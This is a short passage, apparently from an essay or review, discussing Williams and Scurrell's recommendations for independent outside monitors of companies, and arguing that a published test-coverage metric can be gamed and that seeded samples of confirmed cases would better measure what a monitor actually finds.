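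Williams and Scurrell also warn that outside monitors may become too close to the companies they inspect, or produce reassuring paperwork without finding much. They recommend independent funding, rotating the evaluators and protecting whistleblowers. They also want monitors to publish the share of user groups and risks for which they have a test, a baseline and a threshold for action. A monitor could score 100% on that measure even if all its tests were useless. It would be more informative to give the monitor a sample of records that includes some unlabelled confirmed cases, and publish how many it finds.
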